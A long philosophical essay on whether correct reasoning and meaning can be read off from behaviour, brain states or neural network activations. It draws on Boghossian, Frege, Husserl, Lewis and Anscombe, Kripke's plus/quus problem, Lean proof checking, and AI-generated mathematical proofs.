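# Can correct reasoning and meaning be read off from behaviour or brain states?

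## What it means to reason correctly, and to read a thought from the body

When a person does a sum or works out where the keys are, muscles move and neurons fire, and an observer with good enough instruments could in principle record all of it. People also describe such episodes in terms that physiology does not use, saying, for instance, that someone was thinking about the keys and drew the right conclusion for a good reason. Philosophers of mind and logic have long disagreed over whether an observer could work out such a description from the physical record, and over what else the observer would need. The question now also matters in practice to neuroscientists who measure brain activity and engineers who inspect artificial neural networks.

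### Three ways to write 42

Ada, Ben and Cleo each write 17 + 25 = 42. Ada adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the ten, and adds 1, 1 and 2 to get the 4. Ben remembers the answer without adding, because a teacher once drilled him on this sum. Cleo adds 7 and 5, writes the 2 and forgets the carry, but then she miscounts 1 + 2 as 4, so her two errors cancel.

All of them reach a true conclusion, and nobody could tell them apart from the paper. But "correct" can also mean that the steps are valid, which is to say that steps of that kind never lead from truths to a falsehood. Cleo fails this test twice over. Ben passes it in a thin way: he takes a single step, from the question to the answer, and since 17 and 25 cannot make anything but 42, the step is safe. Yet if his teacher had drilled him on 43 he would have written 43 just as readily. "Correct" has a stricter sense still, in which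 a person takes a step *because* it is valid, and only Ada is correct in that sense. Correct reasoning, from here on, means what Ada does: reaching a conclusion by steps that support it, and because they support it. ("Support" is wider than "valid", since good evidence can make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.)

Philosophers have described cases like Cleo's and Ben's. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, treat inference as an attempt to get from things one already takes to be true to further truths. Cleo infers invalidly, and so on this view infers badly, even if the conclusion happens to be true. Ben resembles the dogs that Leibniz, in *Monadology* (begun in 1714), describes as howling at the sight of a stick because they remember the pain. Leibniz wrote that this kind of memory "imitates reason" but differs from it, and he thought people rely on it in three-quarters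 of what they do. Ben could still have a good reason of another sort. If he thinks "I learned this sum, and I remember sums reliably", he is reasoning about his memory, perhaps well, but not about tens and units.

To tell the three apart, an observer would want to know what they would write for sums they have not done. A disposition is what a person or thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. Ada is disposed to write 63 when someone gives her 38 + 25, while Ben may have no answer to write. Cleo's case is harder, because she may add perfectly well on most days. If so, her competence, the ability she has, is sound, even though her performance, what she does on this occasion, includes two slips. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) define a performance error as one that occurs when a system's normal working is interrupted, either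 by another system or by something at a lower level, such as a neural fault. In some kinds of aphasia, for example, brain damage stops a person from producing sentences while knowledge of the language survives. Performance is therefore weak evidence of whether someone has or lacks a competence. Judged on one sum, Ben looks like the better adder, but Cleo may well be better. Millière and Buckner (2026) give the same warning about machines in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

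### What makes a step an inference

The difficult word in the definition of correct reasoning is "because". In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) uses a simple case in which someone recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained last night then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The difficulty is explaining what makes this an inference rather than just one thought after another.

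Inference requires more than one belief causing another. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man believes that he sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. Requiring a more direct cause does not solve the problem. A habitually depressed man may think "I am having so much fun" and always go straight on to think of all the suffering in the world, without inferring anything. Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition, adapted from the logician Gottlob Frege, under which a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because she does. The condition applies to bad inferences as well as good ones, so Cleo can meet it while getting her columns wrong, but Ben does not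 meet it if the answer simply comes to him.

The condition may demand too much. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks that the friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and looks behind the hedge. He seems to be reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another. Boghossian raises this difficulty himself, along with a regress that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief that works as an extra premise. Then the thinker must take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which requires another belief, and so on without end, so the thinker never reaches the conclusion.

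Boghossian's preferred solution is that the thinker follows a rule, here *modus ponens*, which licenses "q" given "p" and "if p then q". But applying a rule seems to involve seeing that the present case falls under it and concluding what it requires, which is already an inference. He thinks that following a rule is not just a disposition to act in line with it. One reason, which he takes from Saul Kripke, is that our dispositions are finite while the rule covers infinitely many cases. Another is that the rule is meant to explain the disposition, which cannot explain itself. He ends by accepting that rule-following cannot be analysed in other terms, and he allows that reasoning may then be as hard to fit into a naturalistic picture of the world as consciousness is.

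Several philosophers would rather give up the Taking Condition than accept this consequence, as Wright (2012) recommended in reply to Boghossian. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. McHugh and Way accept that a reasoner *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion, in the sense that she uses them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did, but deny that she must represent the support to herself. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes instead that a good account should explain why it is so odd to infer one thing from another while judging that the first does not support the second. It would be odd, for example, for Ada to announce that 7 and 5 make 12, so she will carry the ten, though this gives her no reason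 to carry anything. Boghossian later conceded some of this, sorting inferences into grades and putting the rain example among quick inferences in which there seems to be no state of taking at all. The Taking Condition therefore looks too strong as a condition on every inference, including children's. Its critics still need to explain how Ada differs from Ben, and McHugh and Way acknowledge that something must distinguish inference from mere causation.

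Functional accounts try to explain the difference in less demanding terms, by how one mental state leads to another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum begin by contrasting inference with association. If a strange experiment has led someone to associate the American president with the eventual explosion of the sun, repeated exposure to one without the other will break the link, but good arguments that the two are unrelated will not. Inferences do respond to evidence, so a person who learns that bananas are really red stops inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition between mental states a bare inferential transition when the states have a sentence-like structure and the transition happens in virtue of that structure, by a logical rule built into the architecture of the mind, with no other factor producing the result. The thinker need not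 represent the rule, so Carroll's regress does not arise.

She need not be conscious of the step either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then "p" for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they did not notice it. They were then quicker to handle "q". When the masked item was "q", they were no quicker to handle "p". This is what we would expect if the mind were following *modus ponens* and not merely linking two ideas that had appeared together.

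On this account, Ben has an association, while Ada infers if she actually uses the thought that a column total of ten or more requires a carry. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer no view about justification, and they leave open whether the mind's built-in logic is a good one. A mind with a bad rule built into its architecture would still be inferring, so an observer needs a separate standard of good inference to judge whether any mind infers correctly.

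### Content, and Leibniz's mill

Whether Ada's sum is correct depends on what her figures mean. In base eight, "17" stands for fifteen and "25" for twenty-one. Their total, thirty-six, is written "44", so her answer of "42" would be a mistake. The content of a thought or sentence is what it is about and what it says, and this is what allows it to be true or false. A theory of content has to allow for false contents, as when Cleo thinks that 1 and 2 make 4. Philosophers call it misrepresentation when a state has a content that is false of the case at hand.

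Leibniz gave an early and famous statement of the difficulty of finding content in the body in section 17 of *Monadology*. He imagined a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another" and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance, a thing without parts, and never to a machine.

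Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, argues that the premise concerns what sizes, shapes and motions can explain, and that the mill only illustrates this. He finds no basis in the text for reading it as a point about what the visitor fails to see. To get from the claim that these properties cannot explain perception to the conclusion that the mill contains none, Leibniz relies on a principle he held from early on, that bodies have only those properties that one can derive from their essence. Both the premise and the principle are open to doubt. The visitor may be unable to conceive how moving parts could add up to a perception because the visitor does not know enough, and Leibniz conceded in 1702 that calling a thing inconceivable proves nothing unless one shows where it conflicts with reason.

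So the mill shows only that someone can watch a mechanism work without knowing what its movements mean. This is a weaker claim than that machines cannot think, but it is harder to deny. If the mill were an adding machine, a visitor could watch one cog push another and have no idea that the push carries a ten. With the designer's drawings, the visitor could tell.

### Fixing, recovering and reading off

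Arguments about minds and brains often slide between three claims:

1. Physical facts fix thought. The usual term is supervenience: one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. If thought supervenes on the physical, then no world could match ours in every physical respect while Ada was thinking something else.
2. An observer can recover thought from physical facts with outside information, meaning whatever the observer needs beyond the present physical state. A rule of logic, labelled examples, a history or a designer's specification would all count.
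3. An observer can read thought off directly, learning its content or its correctness from physical observation alone.

Someone can deny that thoughts can be read off directly and still hold that physical facts fix them. A banknote is genuine, rather than a perfect forgery, because of where and how it was printed. Those are physical facts, and a clerk could discover them from the bank's records, but not by examining the note. The facts that fix what something is may therefore lie outside it. It may be that the whole physical world, including its past, fixes what Ada thinks, while the present state of her brain does not.

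A researcher might train a decoder, a statistical model that predicts from brain activity what a person is hearing or thinking. Its success would not show that the mind is physical, because decoding requires only a steady correlation between brain activity and thought, which even a philosopher who believes in an immaterial mind could accept. The researcher also had to label the training recordings, so someone already knew what the person was hearing or thinking.

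The claim that correct reasoning and meaning cannot be read directly from behaviour or brain states is interesting if it means that an observer must start with some facts about meaning or validity to infer any others. If it meant only that observers need background knowledge, it would be true, but it would apply equally to temperature, since a doctor reading a thermometer relies on its calibration. The difference, if there is one, lies in the kind of knowledge needed. A thermometer's calibration involves only physical quantities, whereas a decoder's labels describe thoughts and the standard for Ada's sum is a rule of arithmetic.

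### Neural networks and language models

The same claims apply to artificial neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. Together, the activations make up the network's internal state at that moment, which engineers can record in full. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce a measure of error. A language model is a network that has learned from a large amount of text how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the tokens before it. It generates text by adding one probable token after another. As Millière and Buckner explain, developers then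 train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, and they train the most advanced models to write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Given 17 + 25, such a model can write out Ada's procedure line by line, including the carry, whether or not its activations went through anything like that procedure.

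## Why causal laws do not say which steps are valid

Suppose that a physiologist had recorded everything that happened in Ada's brain while she added 17 and 25, and everything in Cleo's while she made the two slips that cancelled out. In both recordings one state of the brain leads to the next, and the same laws of chemistry and electricity cover both. Cleo's neurons break no law when she forgets the carry. Since the late nineteenth century philosophers have built an argument on this observation, which runs roughly as follows:

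1. A physiological description of thinking gives the successive states of a brain and the laws by which one state brings about another.
2. Those laws hold for every step a brain takes, valid or invalid.
3. So the fact that a step obeys the laws does not show whether it is valid.
4. Validity has to do with truth, and physiologists describe states and laws without mentioning truth.
5. So a physiological description alone cannot sort the valid steps from the invalid ones.

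The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth is ambiguous. The same laws apply to both women, but their states differ, and a physiologist with enough recordings might well find some physical difference between steps like Ada's and steps like Cleo's. The laws of motion also apply equally to a gunner's hits and misses, yet anyone who knows a shell's path and the target's position can work out whether it hit. But nobody could tell from the path alone that the target was the barn and not the field beside it. Similarly, a physiologist could perhaps sort steps into two groups by their physical features, but would need a rule of arithmetic to know which group to call correct, or that the steps were worth sorting this way.

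On this reading, the argument tells only against reading correctness off directly, and leaves the claims about fixing and recovering thought alone.

The physiological notion of a fault, such as a seizure or a lesion, does not seem to distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Many healthy people, told that if it rained then the streets are wet, and that the streets are wet, conclude that it rained. This is a fallacy, because a street-cleaning lorry may have wet the streets. And someone with a high fever can still draw a valid conclusion.

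### Frege's phosphorus and Husserl's calculating machine

Gottlob Frege, whose work supplied the Taking Condition, gave an early version of the argument in the introduction to *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He warned against mistaking an account of how a thought arises, in the mind or in the body, for a proof of it. A proposition does not stop being true when people stop thinking about it, any more than the sun goes out when someone shuts her eyes. If it did, he wrote, anyone proving Pythagoras's theorem would have to allow for the phosphorus in the human brain.

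The background to Frege's joke was a slogan popularised by the physiologist Jacob Moleschott, that there is no thought without phosphorus. Frege did not need to deny it. If people with too little phosphorus could not follow a geometrical proof, that would be a discovery about who can learn geometry. The theorem would still be true, and a claim about phosphorus could not be a premise in its proof.

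Frege opposed psychologism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) explains that many authors use the word for the mistake of identifying something non-psychological with something psychological, such as treating the laws of logic as laws about how minds work. In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege asked what a psychologistic logician could say about beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Such a logician could only report that they think in one way and we think in another. Frege thought we could also ask who is right, and he said he would regard such beings as suffering from a previously unknown kind of madness.

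Edmund Husserl made the longest attack on psychologism in the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic* (1900), the first volume of his *Logical Investigations*. One of his arguments was that psychologists reach their laws by generalising from experience, so the laws are approximate and at best probable. Nobody can derive an exact law without exceptions, such as *modus ponens*, from laws of that kind. Husserl also criticised John Stuart Mill at length. Mill had based the principle that a proposition and its denial cannot both be true on the observation that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude one another. But people sometimes believe contradictory things. If the principle were about minds, each of these people would be a counterexample to it, but in practice we conclude that the person is muddled.

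Husserl also thought that his opponents confused two kinds of law: those that a judgement must satisfy to be correct and those that cause it to occur. He gave the example of a calculating machine. Mechanical laws govern which figures appear, and the figures appear in the order that arithmetic requires. But a physical explanation of the machine's movements would cite the laws of mechanics, not those of arithmetic. The machine understands neither itself nor the meaning of its results. Husserl conceded that human thinking might work in a similar way. He argued only that a theory of the brain's mechanism would not be a theory of logic.

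If the tooth that carries the ten in an adding machine has broken off, the machine will show 32 for 17 + 25. The laws of mechanics explain this result as completely as they would have explained 42. An engineer who knew only mechanics could predict the 32, but to recognize it as a mistake, she would also need to know some arithmetic and know that the machine is for adding.

If the laws of logic are not about thinking, why should thinking follow them? Husserl answered that they become rules when someone has an aim. Whenever p and "if p then q" are both true, q is true, so anyone who wants to believe truths can safely infer q from the other two. *A Realist Analysis of the Relationship Between Logic and Experience*, which develops Husserl's critique, extends this to machines. It treats the laws of logic as statements about how the truth of propositions depends on their form, and argues that this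 explains how an algorithm that mirrors those laws can advance knowledge while operating purely mechanically. Lopes (2022), in *Phenomenology as Proto-Computationalism*, pairs Husserl with Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view that thinking is computation, because both refused to explain thought by association.

### Whether causes discredit reasons

Frege and Husserl held that causal laws do not settle which inferences are valid. Some writers have gone further, claiming that if physical causes fully explain our thoughts, we have no reason to trust any of those thoughts. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued this in "When I am Dead", a 1920s essay reprinted in *On Being the Right Size*. He wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, he has no reason to suppose that his beliefs are true, because even if they were chemically sound,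 that would not make them logically sound. He would therefore have no reason to suppose that his brain is made of atoms.

The remark about chemistry is Frege's point again, and it is correct. But it does not support the rest, because chemical soundness can fail to guarantee logical soundness without ruling it out.

In *Miracles* (1947), C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian apologist, tried to supply what was missing. He was arguing against naturalism, by which he meant the doctrine that nature, a single interlocking system of events, is all there is. Lewis compared two men who think a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other was bitten by a black dog as a child, and this dog is black. Both explanations account for the man's belief, but the second discredits it. Similarly, nobody looks for the rats that a man with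 delirium tremens reports. Lewis concluded that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. He argued that, according to naturalism, such causes explain every thought, so no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young Catholic philosopher at Oxford, replied to Lewis at the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. Lewis explicitly accepted two of her criticisms, according to Smilde (2011) in *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles*. First, he had called natural causes irrational when he should have called them non-rational. We discount a delirious man's report of rats because we know that delirium produces false reports of rats. Nobody has found that the motion of atoms produces false beliefs in particular, rather than beliefs in general. Second, she criticised his use of "valid". People learn what the word means by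 contrasting good arguments with bad ones, so anyone who asks whether even the good ones are "really" valid has to explain what more he is asking for.

Anscombe also argued that "because" is ambiguous. When we ask why someone believes something, we may be asking what caused the belief or what grounds support it, and an answer to one question does not compete with an answer to the other. In her view, if someone has good reasons, and those really are their reasons, their thought is rational whatever causal statements are also true of them.

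Anscombe illustrated the point in a late talk to the Oxford C. S. Lewis Society, which the blog post *The argument from reason* (2017) quotes at length. The printing machinery wholly determines the marks on a book's pages, but nobody would infer from this that we have no reason to think anything in the book is true or false. She thought Haldane's sentence seems persuasive only because mental processes, unlike printed marks, are mysterious.

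An author did choose the words before the press printed them, but this objection doesn't help Haldane, who argued only from determination by atoms. If what lies behind the machinery matters, his argument needs a further premise about it. The blogger, who sides partly with Lewis, accepts this much. He thinks that blind physical determinism is harmful to reason but that determinism as such is not.

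### Lewis's second attempt

Lewis rewrote the chapter for a new edition of *Miracles* in 1960. *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, as the new version is called, begins its main argument by distinguishing two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he has not got up yet", it introduces a ground, since lying in bed did not make him ill. Reasoning is worth something only if its conclusion has grounds. But a thought is also an event, and in nature every event has a cause. Lewis wrote that "to be caused is not to be proved", and prejudices and delusions have causes too.

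Anscombe could agree so far. Lewis then asked how a lack of grounds could have prevented a belief if a chain of causes stretching back to the beginning of time was always going to produce it. A critical paper published by Internet Infidels restates this step as the claim that, on Lewis's picture of naturalism, the grounds would make no difference, because the causal process would yield the same conclusion without them.

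Lewis rejected the view that one thought can cause another simply by being a ground for it, because people fail to draw most of the consequences of what they think. He concluded that one thought must cause another by being *seen to be* a ground for it, which is close to the Taking Condition that Boghossian later defended. Unlike Boghossian, Lewis also held that the truth a person knows must determine the act of knowing it, and that nothing else may fully explain that act. He compared this to hearing. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears, I am not hearing a bell. Naturalists claim to explain all our thinking by other causes, so in his view they leave no room for knowledge.

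Lewis's comparison works against him. A physiologist can completely explain my hearing a bell, from the vibrating metal through the air and the eardrum to the auditory nerve, and I still hear the bell, because the bell is part of the explanation. When a cold causes the ringing, I would have heard it with no bell at all. So a full causal explanation discredits a belief when the belief would have arisen regardless of the facts, not because the explanation is full. Lewis is still left with a serious question, because the fact that q follows from p is not an event and cannot act on anything as a bell acts on the air. Smilde reports that in 1981 Anscombe judged Lewis's revision a real improvement, but complained that he had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined solely by the thing known. She also thought that nobody yet had an answer to his question about how grounds are connected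 to the occurrence of a belief.

Haldane, meanwhile, had changed his mind. By 1940, in *Why I am a Materialist*, he was defending materialism, though he was careful to add that he did not believe himself to be a machine. In the preface to a 1951 collection, which the web page *A Scientist Strikes Back* reproduces, he admitted that Lewis would have no serious difficulty in showing that he had repeatedly contradicted himself. He withdrew the argument itself in 1954, in a short article called "I Repent an Error". His reason was the computer. The laws of physics govern everything a computing machine does, and its results can nevertheless conform to the laws of logic. (Lewis went on quoting the original sentence in the 1960 edition.)

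Computers partly answer Lewis's question. A device could take in sentences and compare their shapes. It would print "q" when it received "if p then q" and "p", but nothing when it received "if p then q" and "q", because the shapes would not match. The logical relation exerts no physical force on the parts, but the builder has arranged them so that the physical pattern that triggers printing occurs only when the conclusion follows. The absence of grounds therefore does prevent the output, because the triggering pattern is absent too.

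A defender of Lewis can reply that the device works correctly only because its builder understood *modus ponens*. That is true, and it confirms the modest argument of Frege and Husserl, since the builder had to supply the standard herself. But it does not restore Haldane's bolder claim that we have no reason to trust a result if atoms determine it. Atoms determine the device's result, and we have excellent reason to trust that result.

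Naturalists believe that human brains had no such builder, and Lewis denied that natural selection could take her place. He argued that selection favours useful responses, and that no improvement in a response turns it into an insight. He also objected that a naturalist who says useful habits of inference must be reliable is relying on another inference of the kind under suspicion. This second objection is fair, but it applies to every defence of reasoning, including one that appeals to God, so it gives no special reason to reject naturalism. The first is harder to assess. A mechanism can conform to a rule without seeing that the rule is right, and the example of the computer does not explain how such a mechanism could become a thinker who does see it.

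### Statement, proof and kernel

A proof checker is a more sophisticated version of the device that prints "q". Lean, one of the most widely used, is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematics that a computer can check. Work in Lean has three parts. The statement is a sentence in Lean's formal language, for instance that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The proof is further code that is supposed to establish the statement. The kernel is a small program at the centre of Lean that applies a fixed set of rules to the proof and either accepts or rejects it.

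*Modus ponens* shows how the kernel works. In Lean, a proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To prove q, an author applies this function to a proof of p. The kernel checks that the function takes a proof of p and has been given one. If the author commits the wet-streets fallacy and supplies a proof of q instead, the kernel reports an error.

Mathematicians seldom write out every step for the kernel. They use commands called tactics, which search for and assemble a proof. A tactic may contain bugs, and so may a language model that writes the whole proof, but this matters little because the kernel checks the finished proof. The user has to trust the basic axioms, the kernel and the computer it runs on. Frege wanted something like this in 1879, when he designed a notation in which no step of a proof could go unnoticed.

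Voltages in a chip determine whether a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof, and its designers designed it to accept a step only if the step follows. As with Leibniz's mill, someone could record every voltage without learning that a rejected proof contained a fallacy.

### The statement and what its author meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author had in mind. Subtraction is a well-known source of mismatches. The natural numbers in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean requires subtraction to give a natural number for every pair. Its designers therefore adopted the convention that subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 - 3 = 0.

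An author might then write down "a - b + b = a" for all natural numbers, expecting it to hold. For a = 2 and b = 3, the left-hand side is 0 + 3, which is 3, not 2, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. The author will notice the failure and add the condition that b is no larger than a.

The opposite case is more dangerous because it gives no warning. Suppose someone wants to prove that a household following a certain budget never goes into debt, and states this as "income - spending is at least 0", with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof at once, even if the household is in debt, because every natural number is at least 0. The theorem is true and every step of the proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't say that the household stays out of debt.

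Something similar happened in mathematical research in late 2025, though the error was in the wording of the problem, not in Lean's conventions. The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, on a Paul Erdős problem listed as number 124 in an online catalogue. Within hours Aristotle had produced a proof that Lean accepted. Terence Tao then pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Aristotle had solved the version without that hypothesis, which is much easier.

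The problem concerns a set of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d - 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once. The easy version allows d⁰ = 1. In the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, the numbers must have no common factor, and the small powers, starting with 1, are excluded.

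With the 1s available, a short argument is enough. Put all the powers in one list in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Let x be any term on the list after the opening 1s. For each d, let dᵐ be its first power not already used before x, so that dᵐ is at least x. The powers of d that come earlier are 1, d, and so on up to dᵐ⁻¹, and they add up to

(dᵐ - 1)/(d - 1), which is at least (x - 1)/(d - 1).

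Adding this up over every d gives at least x - 1, because the fractions 1/(d - 1) add up to at least 1. So no term exceeds the total of the earlier terms by more than 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of terms from the list. The argument fails without the 1s. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no selection from it adds up to 5, 6 or 8. The hard question is whether such gaps eventually stop.

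Aristotle's proof contained no error, and Lean correctly accepted it. The gap was between the problem Erdős probably had in mind and the one he wrote down decades earlier. To find it, someone had to compare the papers and consider what made the question interesting. Lean's kernel could not do this because its only input is the formal text.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Far more proofs of this kind are now appearing. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families of related results. A family may contain alternative proofs or consequences of a single result, so there are fewer solved problems than manuscripts.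 Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without one could contain errors.

Some errors turned up within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. According to the same article, about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Readers have to check the rest themselves, as they would with a human author. Lean's kernel catches this sort of error in the middle of a proof, but it could miss a sign error in the formal statement.

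Even after Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to check, without its help, whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's theorem and whether the result is new. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the proofs. Its members hold that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding and collective checking. They also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the scientific community cannot use.

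We can judge an argument without judging the reasoner. If Lean has accepted a proof and mathematicians have read its statement with care, nobody needs to know how the model found it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, but a mathematician can ignore those summaries and still accept the theorems. Lean's kernel would still accept the proof if the author had copied it, found it by blind search, or reached it through mistakes that happened to cancel.

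One accepted proof is weak evidence that its author reasons well, for the same reason that a single correct sum was weak evidence about Cleo. Hundreds of long accepted proofs are very unlikely to be luck, and they suggest real competence. But they do not show which method the model used to find them or where that method would fail, because any finite run of right answers also fits deviant rules, such as Saul Kripke's "quus", that match the intended rule in those cases but differ from it in others.

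## Which rule a finite record of behaviour shows

Every sum Ada has done fits the rule of addition, but it also fits countless other rules that agree with addition on all those sums and differ from it on some she has not yet done. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person is following one of these rules rather than another. He drew his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If it succeeds, no fact about Ada, whether or not an observer could read it off directly, determines what she means by "+".

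### Plus and quus

Suppose that Ada has never added a number as large as 57. (If she has, pick a larger number. She has done only finitely many sums, so there is always one she has not reached.) Kripke defines a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone now asks Ada for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic says this is a mistake. According to the sceptic, she used "+" to mean quus in the past, so she should answer 5 if she wants to keep using it the same way. Her earlier answers are no evidence against this. For example, she answered 42 for 17 + 25, which is right for both plus and quus because 17 and 25 are both below 57.

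Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about Ada must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact. He lets her search for it with a perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour. If she still cannot find it, he infers that it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that most philosophers therefore take the challenge to be about what is so, not what we can know.

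Ada may protest that she learned addition as a method, not as a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the two heaps together and counts the lot. The sceptic replies that she has counted only finitely many heaps, so by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the answer is 5.

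Ada could appeal instead to a law of arithmetic, such as "for every x and y, x + (y + 1) is one more than x + y". Quus breaks this law, since 10 quus 56 is 66 and 10 quus 57 is 5. But Ada has used the words "for every" in only finitely many cases too, and the sceptic can take them to mean "for every number below a certain limit". Any instruction she remembers consists of more signs, and the sceptic can ask the same question about them that he asked about "+".

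Mental images and feelings also fail to show which rule someone is following. A picture of two heaps merging fits both rules, because nothing in the picture shows how to apply it to larger heaps. Kripke also imagines someone who gets a distinctive headache whenever they think of "+", and asks how the headache could help anyone decide whether the answer is 125 or 5.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic. A thing is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue after it. Everything that Ada has correctly called green up to now may also be grue, so the sceptic can ask why "green" does not mean grue. The problem also applies to thoughts. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that if Ada thinks in an inner language, its sentences need meanings as much as sentences on paper do, and the same candidates for supplying those meanings fail in the same way.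 The sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion intolerable and self-defeating, so the point of studying the argument is to find where it goes wrong.

### What Ada would say

A physiologist could reply that Ada's past answers are finite in number, but she also has dispositions concerning sums she has never done. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was already disposed to answer 125. Perhaps meaning addition is just being disposed to give the sum. On that view, Ada does not mean quus, as Kripke first defines it, because anyone who meant quus would be disposed to answer 5. A scientist could hope to discover such dispositions by studying how Ada's brain works.

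Kripke made three objections to this reply. He never fully endorsed the sceptical argument as a whole, but Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, notes that Kripke clearly thought these objections were sound.

One problem with appealing to dispositions is that they are finite. Some numbers are so long that Ada would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for such numbers. All of Ada's dispositions then fit both rules.

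People also have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford entry describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if her answers determine which function she means, then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is right. Cipher clerks who encrypt messages with one-time pads deliberately add digits without carrying, so 28 would be the correct answer for them. Boghossian's example is a man who calls horses "horse", but also calls a cow "horse" if it looks enough like a horse on a dark night. If his dispositions determine what he means, his word means "horse or cow", and he makes no mistake when he applies it to the cow.

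Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what Ada *will* answer, whereas what she means bears on what she *should* answer. Philosophers disagree about how much this adds. Boghossian thinks it rests on the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. Others read it more strongly, as a claim that meaning something by a word imposes duties on the speaker. The stronger reading is doubtful, because if Ada enters a false total to cheat the tax office, her answer is incorrect, but she has broken no duty that comes from the meaning of "+". On the weaker reading, a theory has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the same task that the cases of Smith and the man with the cow make difficult.

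### The machine as a symbol

Examining the mechanism that produces the answers may not settle the matter. In sections 193 and 194 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes how we look at a machine, or a drawing of one, and feel that all its future movements are already present in it. We talk as if the parts could move only in this way, and forget that they might bend, break off or melt. He suggests that we are then using the machine as a symbol for a certain way of moving, although a real machine may always do something else.

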